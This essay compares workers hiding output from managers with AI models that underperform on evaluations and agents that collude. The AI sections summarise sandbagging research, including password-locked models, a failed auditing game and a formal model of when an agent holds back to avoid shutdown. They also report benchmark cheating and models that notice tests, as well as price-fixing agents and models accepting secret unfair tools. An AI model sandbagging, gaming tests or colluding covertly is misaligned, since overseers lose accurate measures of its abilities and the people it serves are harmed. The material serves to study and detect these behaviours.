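*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a plant in southern China that employed 14,000 people and could make about one in every 25 mobile phones sold in the world. Management had designed the plant to make work easy to observe. Managers could see across floors as long as several football fields, the colour of a hat showed its wearer's job and rank, and whiteboards and computers displayed each line's hourly output.

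As a foreigner, Bernstein would have stood out on the factory floor, so he placed three Chinese-born undergraduates on the lines as ordinary recruits. Only three managers knew who they were. For eleven working days the students lived in the dormitories and assembled phones, and during breaks they went to an office on another floor to record what they had seen.

Their workmates soon taught them two ways of doing many jobs, one of which was for when a manager or customer was in sight. For example, operators had to fit each circuit board with a cover and a bar-code sticker. The official method was to apply the stickers one at a time, then take every board out of its rack again to scan it. The operators instead scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll and applied them with one hand, so they handled each board only once. One student estimated that this was at least four times as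 fast. When an inspector was nearby and the line was not busy, the operators went back to the official method.

Workers also cut the fingertips off their protective gloves, and some checked two phones at once. The rules allowed one operator per station, but a student counted 17 people at 13 stations on part of one line. When an important visitor was expected, a colleague led the extra workers away to a rest area. The whiteboard at the front of the line showed exactly the target of 240 units every hour, regardless of the computer's count. The wiremen at Hawthorne had smoothed their reports in a similar way.

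The layout of the plant made all this easier. Operators could see a coloured hat from far away, and the workers who carried materials around the floor passed on warnings. Junior supervisors acted as lookouts. One line leader said the best leaders kept "one eye closed and one eye open". That would also describe the group chief at Hawthorne and many of the service staff in Roy's shop.

### Why they hid useful methods

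The company paid these workers a flat amount per shift, so they had no piece rate to protect. Workers whose line finished early just stood and waited. The students saw no punishment worse than a few warnings.

The operators' usual explanation was that managers did not understand the work. They thought that an operator who revealed a better method would get into trouble for breaking the rules, or would have to prove that the method worked. A training coordinator who had spent nine years at the plant said that operators had valuable ideas but lacked the data managers wanted. People who repeated a task 2,400 times a shift had little time to collect it, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty.

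The hidden methods helped the lines meet their targets, so most of this was not output restriction in the usual sense. The operators produced less than they could mainly when somebody was watching, because they then switched to the slower method. Suppose a line makes 240 units an hour when left alone and 200 when a manager is in sight. The company loses 80 units if the manager watches for two hours of an eight-hour shift, and 320 if the manager watches for the whole shift. A manager who watches the whole shift will also believe that 200 units an hour is the most the line can make.

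The hiding still harmed the company in other ways. Lines that had not discovered a shortcut could not benefit from it while another line kept it hidden. The extra workers also made the targets look easier than they were. If the records list 13 people for work that took 17, output per person appears 31 percent higher than it is, and management may base its next target on that figure. Roy's operators instead deceived the time-study man by making jobs look harder.

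### The curtain experiment

Bernstein returned ten months later with two other students to test the effect of making the lines more visible. While engineers were putting up a curtain between two lines, an operator said that her line could be much more productive if curtains closed it off completely, and he tested her idea instead.

Sixteen lines, each with a day shift and a night shift, were making wireless data cards. He chose two lines at random and surrounded them with curtains for five months. Managers could still walk in, and the computer system still reported every line's output and defects. The table gives the average number of defect-free units per hour.

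| | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines, both shifts | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Other lines, both shifts | 219.1 | 218.2 |
| Curtained lines, day | 220.1 | 233.1 |
| Other lines, day | 219.2 | 215.4 |
| Curtained lines, night | 211.7 | 246.9 |
| Other lines, night | 218.9 | 220.9 |

The curtained lines gained 24 units an hour while the others lost about one, a difference of 25 units, or 11.5 percent. Bernstein describes the gain as up to 10 to 15 percent. The estimate falls to about 15 units an hour, or 7 percent, in models that allowed for differences between individual lines.

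Operators gave three reasons for the rise and considered them about equally important. They could move between stations to clear a bottleneck without attracting attention. They could try out ideas before having to defend them, and the students listed 16 such experiments in the first week. They also wasted less time hiding and dealing with passers-by who chatted or picked up the cards. On one line, the supervisor had operators copy down English error messages they could not read, got an engineer to translate them and posted the translations beside the computers. Operators could then fix simple faults themselves instead of waiting for help.

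The workers still hid their real hourly output from management. They moved the whiteboard outside the curtain and kept writing smooth figures on it, while a screen inside showed the real ones.

### Other explanations for the gain

The operators might have worked harder because they felt specially chosen, which would be a Hawthorne effect. Bernstein's main evidence against this comes from the night shift, which believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. Compared with the other lines, output rose by 33 units an hour at night and by 17 during the day. But the crews swapped shifts about once a month, so the night workers soon worked days and could see that nothing special was happening. Their mistaken belief therefore probably guarded against a Hawthorne effect best in the first weeks. The gain also lasted, which is some further evidence, since novelty usually wears off.

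The curtains may have created a team as well as privacy. The operator who suggested them hoped they would make the line feel more like a team, and the curtained lines became the loudest in the factory. Bernstein thinks privacy mattered more, but he bases this on interviews and the students' observations. The experiment could not separate the two effects. The students also thought Chinese workers were especially reluctant to expose a colleague's mistake in public, which would make privacy more valuable in China than in some other countries.

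The curtained lines were chosen at random, so they probably weren't better to begin with, but there were only two of them, and a few unusually able people could have affected the result. Bernstein could not take the curtains down to see whether output fell again, because managers would not allow changes in the busy season, and by January most of the lines were closing and fewer than half of the operators had returned from the New Year holiday.

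Five months also gave the company little time to respond. Its analysts noticed the higher output after about a month. If management had then raised the target for curtained lines, the operators would have had the same reason to hold back as Mathewson's bearing inspector, and the curtain would have made holding back easier.

### When watching helps

Bernstein concludes that a group can get privacy at work if something blocks the view, such as a wall or a curtain, or if outsiders can see the work but cannot interpret it. Where management removes the walls, he argues, workers rely on signals and staged performances, which take effort and give managers a false picture. Managers can stage performances too. He cites Melville Dalton's 1959 account of managers who were told to make surprise inspections and telephoned ahead with the time and the route.

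But closer observation does not always backfire. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, found that employees whose work was assessed more often performed better on call quality. Ravid, White and colleagues combined the results of many studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* and found no improvement in performance from monitoring that had no explicit purpose. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive. Bernstein (2017), in *Making Transparency Transparent*, accepts that observation can motivate people and spread knowledge, but argues that management researchers have mostly taken the observer's side and forgotten that people who are watched can choose what to show.

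These findings are compatible if the effect of observation depends on what is observed. A call-quality score measures something close to what the employer wants, and an employee can hardly stage a good call without making one. At the phone factory, managers on the floor compared workers' movements with a posted procedure, which was easy to stage and often slower than the workers' own methods. The curtain hid those movements, but the company still counted the good units. A curtain would have been much riskier in Roy's shop, where the operators controlled how much output the company saw.

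### Pay relative to the average

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, used personnel records from a British fruit farm to compare pickers' productivity under two pay schemes. At first the farm paid each picker according to how her output compared with the group's average. If q is the amount she picks in an hour, q̄ the average for the group and w the pay of an average picker, then

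pay per hour = w × q / q̄

Suppose ten people are picking and w is £5.

| Kilos picked in an hour | Fast picker's pay | Pay of each of the others | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks 10 | – | £5.00 | £50 |
| One picks 15, nine pick 10 | £7.14 | £4.76 | £50 |
| Everyone picks 15 | – | £5.00 | £50 |
| Everyone picks 6 | – | £5.00 | £50 |

The pickers share £50 however much they pick, so the fast picker's extra £2.14 comes out of the others' pay. In a factory, a rate cut might come days or weeks after somebody worked too fast, or not at all. Here the formula cuts the rate for everyone immediately, from 50 pence a kilo to just under 48. As a group, the pickers do best if they all slow down, since they earn the same for less effort. But each can earn more by speeding up while the others hold back.

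The farm then changed to a plain piece rate, under which a picker's speed did not affect anyone else's pay. The average worker's productivity was at least 50 percent higher than under relative pay.

Self-interest alone does not easily explain such a large rise. At a plain rate of 50 pence a kilo, the fast picker in the example would earn £2.50 for her extra five kilos, compared with £2.14 under relative pay. In a group of forty, she would earn £2.41 under relative pay, because one person hardly moves the average. Pickers who cared only about their own pay should therefore have worked about as hard under either scheme. The economists concluded that the pickers took partial account of what their effort cost the others. If the picker in the example treats each pound her workmates lose as a loss of 30 pence to herself, the extra five kilos are worth £1.50 to her instead of £2.14, which may not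 be worth the effort.

Output can differ before and after a change in pay for other reasons, such as riper fruit or growing skill. Those reasons do not easily explain the pattern within the relative scheme. The pickers held back more when they worked alongside friends, but not on a crop tall enough to block their view of one another. Simple kindness would have led them to hold back on that crop too, since a friend loses the same money whether or not she can see who caused the loss. They evidently held back on the understanding that others would do the same, and they needed to be able to check.

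The same three economists, Rasul, Barankay and Bandiera (2006), followed this cooperation over time in *The evolution of cooperative norms*. They found that pickers held back more when their colleagues had spent longer under relative pay. New arrivals briefly disrupted the restraint and then adopted it, much as newcomers at Midvale and in Roy's shop had learned the limit from older hands. Under piece rates, neither experience of the relative scheme nor the arrival of new workers affected productivity, so tiredness among experienced pickers or keenness among newcomers is unlikely to explain the pattern.

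The farm study compares one pay scheme with another, and nobody measured how fast the pickers could have worked, so it does not show that piece rates end restriction. In factories, piece rates often caused it. Pickers may also have less reason to fear a rate cut than machine-shop workers do. Yields change with the field and the weather, so management learns less about the next job from a fast day's picking than from a fast day on a drill that makes the same part for months.

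### What workers can see of each other

In the envelope experiment, people who could neither see each other's pace nor talk hardly held back as a group. The fruit pickers did hold back when they could watch each other. The two studies suggest that a group needs some way to coordinate or to check on its members before it can restrict output, even when everyone in it would gain. Talking can partly make up for not seeing each other's pace, as it did among the envelope stuffers.

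But workers who can see each other can also speed up. Mas and Moretti found in 2009 that supermarket cashiers became more productive when faster colleagues could see them. Inside the curtains at the phone factory, operators watched and helped each other more than before, and output went up. Their pay did not depend on how fast their workmates were, and they took pride in beating the other lines, whereas on the fruit farm a fast workmate cost everyone money. Hiding the pickers from each other would probably have raised output even under relative pay, but separating the phone operators would have stopped them from clearing bottlenecks together.

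## AI models that underperform on tests

AI models can underperform as a group only if each of them can underperform on its own. To do this, a model must recognise when it is being tested, know how to score lower than it could, and have a reason to do so. There is good evidence that models can do the first two. Whether they would have their own reason to underperform is harder to study, because in most experiments the researchers supplied the reason, either by telling a model to underperform or by training it to.

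### Models told to underperform

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) credit Teun van der Weij and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a prompt can make language models do badly specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities. Work from the same year showed that further training can "password-lock" a model so that it performs badly unless its input contains a password.

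Later experiments suggest that more capable models are better at this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises one in which researchers recorded models' normal scores on a broad multiple-choice exam, then told them to hit a particular lower score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions complied more readily. Success also depends on the kind of task. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform on programming tasks, but then produced correct code.

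Doctors face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss, and can check with a multiple-choice test. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows none of the answers gets about 25 right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 10 less than once in a thousand attempts, so a patient who scores 10 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models prompted to underperform. The models favoured answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the right ones. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25, the same as one that guesses, so the test doesn't detect it.

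### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic tested whether evaluators could identify sandbagging models. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, and a "blue team" of about the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests.

The red team made two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by password-locking a large open model so that it answered like a much smaller one unless given the password. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it. The password therefore let the researchers directly measure what a model could do, whereas neither the rate setter nor the observer at Hawthorne could directly measure what the workers could do.

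The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to see whether the blue team would raise false alarms. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, noughts and crosses, and hacking challenges. The blue team could compare each model with a small model it knew to be honest. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, and could train the models only in the second.

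| Model | What it really did | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on a wide range of tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team was right only about Oak, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase it was right about Cedar and Maple. The team would have done better by guessing, although it probably exaggerated its confidence figures because the rules required at least 90 percent confidence to get credit for identifying a sandbagger.

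The team relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Reading had worked in an easier practice game, where one sandbagger made obviously deliberate mistakes. Cedar made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model, and nobody found them suspicious. An AI agent that helped with the reading flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 percent as suspiciously close to half.

The blue team's most embarrassing mistake was to take Yew's ordinary failures as signs of deceit. Yew was the same small model that the team was using as its honest baseline, with extra layers that only made it look bigger, and the team expected a bigger model to do better. The rate setter in Roy's shop made a similar mistake when he cut an honest operator's time because he expected every operator to pad it.

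Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Oak gained 8 points on the hacking challenges, which rightly made the team suspicious of it. But harmless models often improved as much or more, each in response to different prompts. Cedar improved less than the honest model used for comparison.

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer, did better. The blue team trained its probes on models playing honest and dishonest characters, then looked for the same internal pattern during the tests. The probes gave clearly higher readings on Cedar across many tests, but some of the odd habits also raised the readings, and the probes did not work on Oak. The team could not tell how far to trust the probes, so it gave them little weight, which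 was a mistake in Cedar's case.

After the game, the researchers added random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model hold back. On tests where a model was sandbagging, its best score under noise averaged about 9 percent above its normal score, compared with 4 percent on other tests. In models that the researchers had only prompted to sandbag, noise typically doubled the score. Experiments with prompted models may therefore make sandbagging look easier to detect than it would be in a model trained to do it.

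### Training as a way to measure ability

Elicitation means getting an AI system to show its full ability, through better prompts or further training. In the second phase, the blue team chose one problem per test that the tested model had struggled with. It then trained the model repeatedly on a transcript of a stronger model solving that problem. Cedar's scores jumped above the level that the password alone could produce. The team ran out of time to do the same for the hacking challenges, so it missed Oak. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

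Training on a single science example raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 points at noughts and crosses. Oak held back on only one test, and its training had to use that test, since examples from others had no effect. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, did not help with either model.

Training also improved harmless models, which is why it produced false alarms. The improvement has three possible sources:

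gain = s + u + n

A model's gain from the example is the sum of three parts: ability it was deliberately withholding (s), ability it had but failed to show for innocent reasons, such as misunderstanding the answer format (u), and what it newly learned from the example (n). The blue team could see only the total. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions although it was withholding nothing, and that was the smallest gap that made a model a sandbagger under the rules. Oak gained 35 points, but the password accounted for only 13 of them, so most of the gain came from u and n. At noughts and crosses, n could be very large because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the example.

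An evaluator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release doesn't need to separate s from u, since a user might later bring out either. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a model on the tested task before trusting its score on a dangerous-capability test. They still want better ways to detect sandbagging, because a developer who only removes it never finds out whether the model was trying to deceive anyone. The method's drawback is the third part, n. Training can make a model look more dangerous than the one users will get, though in a safety test it is better to overestimate danger than to underestimate it.

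The method needs a correct example, and for open-ended work such as research there may be none. Rewarding good results instead works only if somebody can judge them. Hidden abilities may also be easier to draw out of password-locked models than out of a model with its own reasons for hiding them. The exercise involved one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice game. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model. The exercise is good evidence that a capable team can fail to spot a sandbagger, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

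Cedar and Oak also didn't need to reason about whether to hold back, because the red team had directly trained them to underperform. A model that has to decide this for itself may leave signs of it in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag undetected without special training, but they do not rule it out.

### When scoring low pays

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, give a mathematical explanation of why a model would want to score low, which the auditing game does not explain. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, as a gambler chooses between slot machines. In this version, the agent must also survive an evaluation.

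The evaluation consists of T tests, and a higher score means a more dangerous answer. The agent prefers dangerous actions, so its scores are also its rewards. If its running total reaches a limit, h*, the evaluator shuts it down or retrains it, and it loses all the rewards it has accumulated. If the total stays below h*, the agent runs unsupervised for another T′ rounds and always takes its preferred action, which gives an average reward of μ per round.

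Let h be the agent's total so far. Let β be the least by which the safest option improves its chance of surviving the evaluation, compared with any other option, and let ε be the most immediate reward it could give up by choosing that option. For an agent near enough to the limit, the result that Dyer and colleagues prove can be rearranged to say that it will choose the safest option whenever

β(h + T′μ) ≥ ε

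Pieceworkers held back under much the same condition, except that they feared a lower piece rate, while the agent faces being stopped altogether.

Suppose the limit is 200, the agent's total is 150 and one test remains. In the paper's main example, the agent's favourite option scores 78.4 on average but has only a 10 percent chance of keeping it under the limit, compared with 97 percent for the safest option. If 100 free rounds follow, the agent stands to gain 7,840 points and could lose its current 150. The safest option's 87-percentage-point advantage is therefore worth 0.87 × 7,990, or about 6,950 points. The agent gives up about one point in immediate reward by choosing it, because the favourite option's high scores would mostly take it over the limit. If its total were 100, the highest possible score of 90 would leave it under the limit, and it would have no reason to hold back.

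In simulations with 50 tests and a limit of 1,000, the best strategy was to give dangerous answers on about the first five to ten tests and then mostly hold back. With a limit of 200, which three very dangerous answers would exceed, the agent had to hold back much sooner.

Dyer and colleagues use this pattern to tell sandbagging from incompetence. For a sequence of scores r, they calculate f₀(r), the probability that an agent following the best sandbagging strategy would produce it, and f₁(r), the probability that an incompetent agent would. They assume that the incompetent agent can give only the safest kind of answer. If f₁(r)/f₀(r) exceeds a chosen cut-off, they classify the agent as incompetent, and otherwise as a sandbagger. A few high scores followed by many low ones suggest sandbagging. The output of the fastest wiremen at Hawthorne showed a similar pattern, falling most between morning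 and afternoon.

In 10,000 simulated runs of each kind of agent, the test was almost always right when the limit was 500, however many free rounds the agent expected afterwards. When the limit was 100 and the agent expected only 100 free rounds, the test was almost useless. A sandbagger facing such a strict limit has to hold back from the first test, so its scores look just like an incompetent agent's, and a better statistical test would not help much.

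Evaluators face a trade-off, because a strict limit keeps out more dangerous models but also makes a strategic model harder to recognise. Dyer and colleagues suggest not letting the agent know how strict the limit is or how much freedom it will get afterwards. That may be difficult when developers publish their safety policies and later models can read them.

The model assumes an agent that already wants to do harm and understands the evaluation, so it cannot show that any real system has such aims. The test also requires the evaluator to know the agent's options and payoffs. Real models fail in many ways besides always giving the safest answer. The study did not apply the test to a language model.

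### Current models without special training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. But it also ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

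Finding no sandbagging is weak evidence if the method could have missed it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of a check on an earlier model, in which an AI grader read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and looked for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without mentioning it in its reasoning, but thezvi doubts that this will stay true of more capable models. Cedar also shows that a model can underperform without leaving any sign for a reader to find, though only after people had trained it to.

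Outside reviewers have had limited means of checking. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the evaluation group METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Some models have also reportedly held back without being told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues as evidence that some models strategically underperform unprompted, although Taylor and colleagues note that the scenarios were contrived. The news site NCT reported in April 2026 that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had deliberately scored low on evaluations. The NCT report is a secondhand summary of a 244-page document, so it is a reason not to rule out unprompted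 sandbagging, but it isn't good evidence of how it happens.

A low score can have causes other than sandbagging. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 quit 63 percent of a set of research tests without running an experiment. The model could have been sandbagging, but it could also have misjudged the task or given up. Roy's timing department also had difficulty working out why an operator turned in 45 points an hour.

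The evidence that current models notice tests is much stronger. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

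In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it did so in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added to the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one environment. It resembles how workers in the bank wiring room changed their behaviour when the foreman walked in, but the model was hiding misconduct rather than ability.

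Most documented cases of current models gaming ability tests involve scoring too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the UK institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the task. One would expect inflated scores if training mostly rewards high scores. A model would need some further reason to score low, such as the threat of retraining in the prompts used in *Propensities Please* (2026). Those prompts gave the model the goal of helping as many users as possible, warned that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would end its chance to do so, and told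 it to underperform covertly on such tests.

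## AI agents that fixed prices without being told to

A group that wants to restrict its output has to settle on a common level and keep to it. The fruit pickers did this by watching each other, but the envelope stuffers hardly managed it without talking. Pricing games show how AI agents do it in a similar situation, where each participant gains by breaking a limit that benefits the group.

Collusion is cooperation between parties against the interest of whoever set or oversees their task. Tacit coordination is collusion that the parties reach without an explicit agreement, by watching and anticipating one another.

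### Why sellers should undercut each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with a Bertrand pricing game. In the textbook version, several sellers offer the same product, each sets a price every round, and customers buy from the cheapest.

Suppose three sellers each pay $10 wholesale, and 90 customers are willing to pay up to $20. If all three charge $20, each sells to 30 customers and earns $300. A seller who drops to $19 gets all 90 customers and earns $810. The others then have to charge even less, and the price falls until it barely covers the $10.

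If the game goes on for many rounds, the sellers also have to think about the price war that undercutting may start. The condition for pieceworkers applies here as well. With n sellers sharing a total profit of M, an undercutter gains almost M − M/n in one round. If a price war then wipes out all profit, it loses M/n in every later round. Keeping the price high is the better choice when

δ > 1 − 1/n

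where δ is again the weight a seller gives to the next round's money. With three sellers δ must exceed 0.67, and with eight it must exceed 0.875. High prices should therefore be harder to sustain with more sellers, and laboratory experiments confirm this, as Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic ran the game with three to eight agents. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

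Anthropic also ran the game without direct communication. The agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public price board.

The messages in the private channel are stronger evidence of collusion than the matching prices, because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Sellers who compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to $10 in the example above. Anthropic describes the matching as collusion but does not report how far prices stayed above cost or how many games it ran.

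These agents were also following their instructions. An agent that keeps prices high serves the seller it works for at customers' expense, whereas the pieceworkers in Roy's shop limited their output at their own employer's expense. The pricing game therefore shows that agents can find a common limit and keep to it, but not that they would do so against the interests of whoever gave them the task.

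### How agents settle on a price without talking

Lee tested tacit coordination in more detail, in a market where customers prefer some products to others and do not all buy from the cheapest seller. Four language models each ran one seller for 200 rounds. They could see the last 20 rounds of prices and their own short notes, but could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention rivals' strategies.

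The competitive price in this market is 1.33, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is 2.05. If one seller drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, its profit for the round rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's falls to 0.08. The table shows the results when copies of one model ran all four sellers. The second column gives the share of the extra profit available from perfect collusion that they captured.

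| Model | Share of the collusive gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

The GPT sellers did badly because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

Claude and Gemini sellers had a head start in finding a common price because Claude sellers opened at exactly 2.50 and Gemini sellers at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases for each model. They lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. In four of the twenty Gemini runs, the sellers got stuck at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. They described this in their notes as a stable cooperative arrangement.

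After round 30, Claude and Gemini sellers rarely punished a rival who undercut them, lowering their prices in the next round only 18 percent of the time for Claude and 22 percent for Gemini. Economists usually explain tacit collusion by the threat of a price war. Similarly, factory workers kept to a quota partly because their workmates would punish them for breaking it. But in Lee's markets, prices seem to have stayed high largely because the sellers had stopped adjusting them.

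Markets with a mixture of models captured an average of 31 percent of the collusive gain, compared with 40 percent for single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers together captured 92 percent, while a market with one seller from each of the four models captured 2 percent. The choice of models may therefore matter more than variety, but none of the effects for particular mixtures remained significant once Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. Lee also used each company's cheapest model at its minimum reasoning setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

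### When copies think alike

Identical opening prices are one example of a wider pattern of agents making the same choices. Anthropic asked 30 agents built on the same model to create a computer game together, and 18 of them named their first branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Two of these agents picked at random would both have chosen that name 35 percent of the time. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

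Copies of a model may arrive at the same number without being taught it, because they reason the same way from the same information, whereas factory workers had to learn their output limit from each other.

The agents' similarity can also destroy cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Suppose two players earn $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns $5 and the other player nothing. When Anthropic had agents play such a game repeatedly and let them talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. An agent can earn the $5 only by defecting while the other player cooperates, and copies of an agent are likely to pick the same moment to defect.

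Similarity between agents also causes problems when they need to do different things. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, and they flooded the system with programs that checked for a free slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) found something similar in the minority game, where players choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win. Among eleven players, one copy of a stronger Gemini model had a small advantage over copies of a weaker one. The advantage disappeared with two or three copies, and six copies did worse than the weaker players. This was a pilot with one pair of models and at most three runs of each arrangement.

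Similar agents therefore make the same choice, whether or not it benefits the group. In a group of copies taking a test, none might be rate busters, or all of them might be. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different companies, but it still expects them to vary less than people would.

### Private channels in a cooperative team

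Agents that work as a team for one employer are closer to the factory case. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured collusion in such teams. In one task, agents acting for software engineers divided up a list of jobs. Each agent knew its own skills and costs, and the team scored higher when it got the important jobs done at low cost without two agents taking the same one.

The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. They did not tell the pair to collude or hint at it. They then measured what the pair did and what it wrote. For actions they used regret, the amount an agent could have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same, and calculated

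advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If each member of the pair could have gained 1 point by switching jobs and each of the others could have gained 3, the pair's advantage is 2. Another AI model rated the evidence of collusion in conversations from 0 to 5.

Of the 19 models tested, 11 had a higher advantage with the private channel than without it, close to the nine or ten expected if the channel made no difference. The advantage rose by an average of 0.31 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The conversation score showed a small but clear rise of 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The channel therefore reliably increased talk that looked like collusion, but did not reliably increase collusion in the agents' actions.

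Some of this talk may have been ordinary teamwork. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent says which job it is taking and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work. The experiment also could not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel to talk on. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, gained a significant advantage in a longer test of 50 paired runs, but the researchers had picked it because it had already shown a large effect.

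When the pair was told to maximise its own joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. More aggressive instructions to deceive the others worked less well in a test with one model. In a simulated hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments, much as a time-checker in Roy's shop could do more for an operator than another operator could.

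Nakamura and colleagues therefore argue for measuring agents' actions as well as reading their messages, much as the Hawthorne researchers went from interviews to observation.

### Whether agents accept an unfair tool

That study gave agents a private channel, whereas *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) let them refuse one. Zeng and Rudzicz offered twelve models two secret tools during four-player games: a private channel to a partner and a set of strategic hints for the pair. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Models faced no penalty for refusing, and the tool started working only if the chosen partner also agreed.

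Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. But both often accepted the same tool when the researchers left out the words about unfairness. Four newer models, tested separately, responded to the wording in much the same way.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
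|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Wording could also reduce acceptance. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models among the original twelve accepted it at most 16 percent of the time. For some models, acceptance also depended on the goal they were given. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 100 percent of the time when its instructions told it to maximise points and survival and 14 percent of the time when they did not, though it always accepted the channel.

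A single model that refused could block many alliances. When GPT-4.1 accepted a hint offer, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 percent of the time, and Claude always refused.

Zeng and Rudzicz also studied how four small models used the tools. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player may challenge a suspected bluff. Partners with a private channel told each other their cards and promised not to challenge each other. They challenged 31 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent without the tool, and their average score per game rose from 10.3 points to 31.8.

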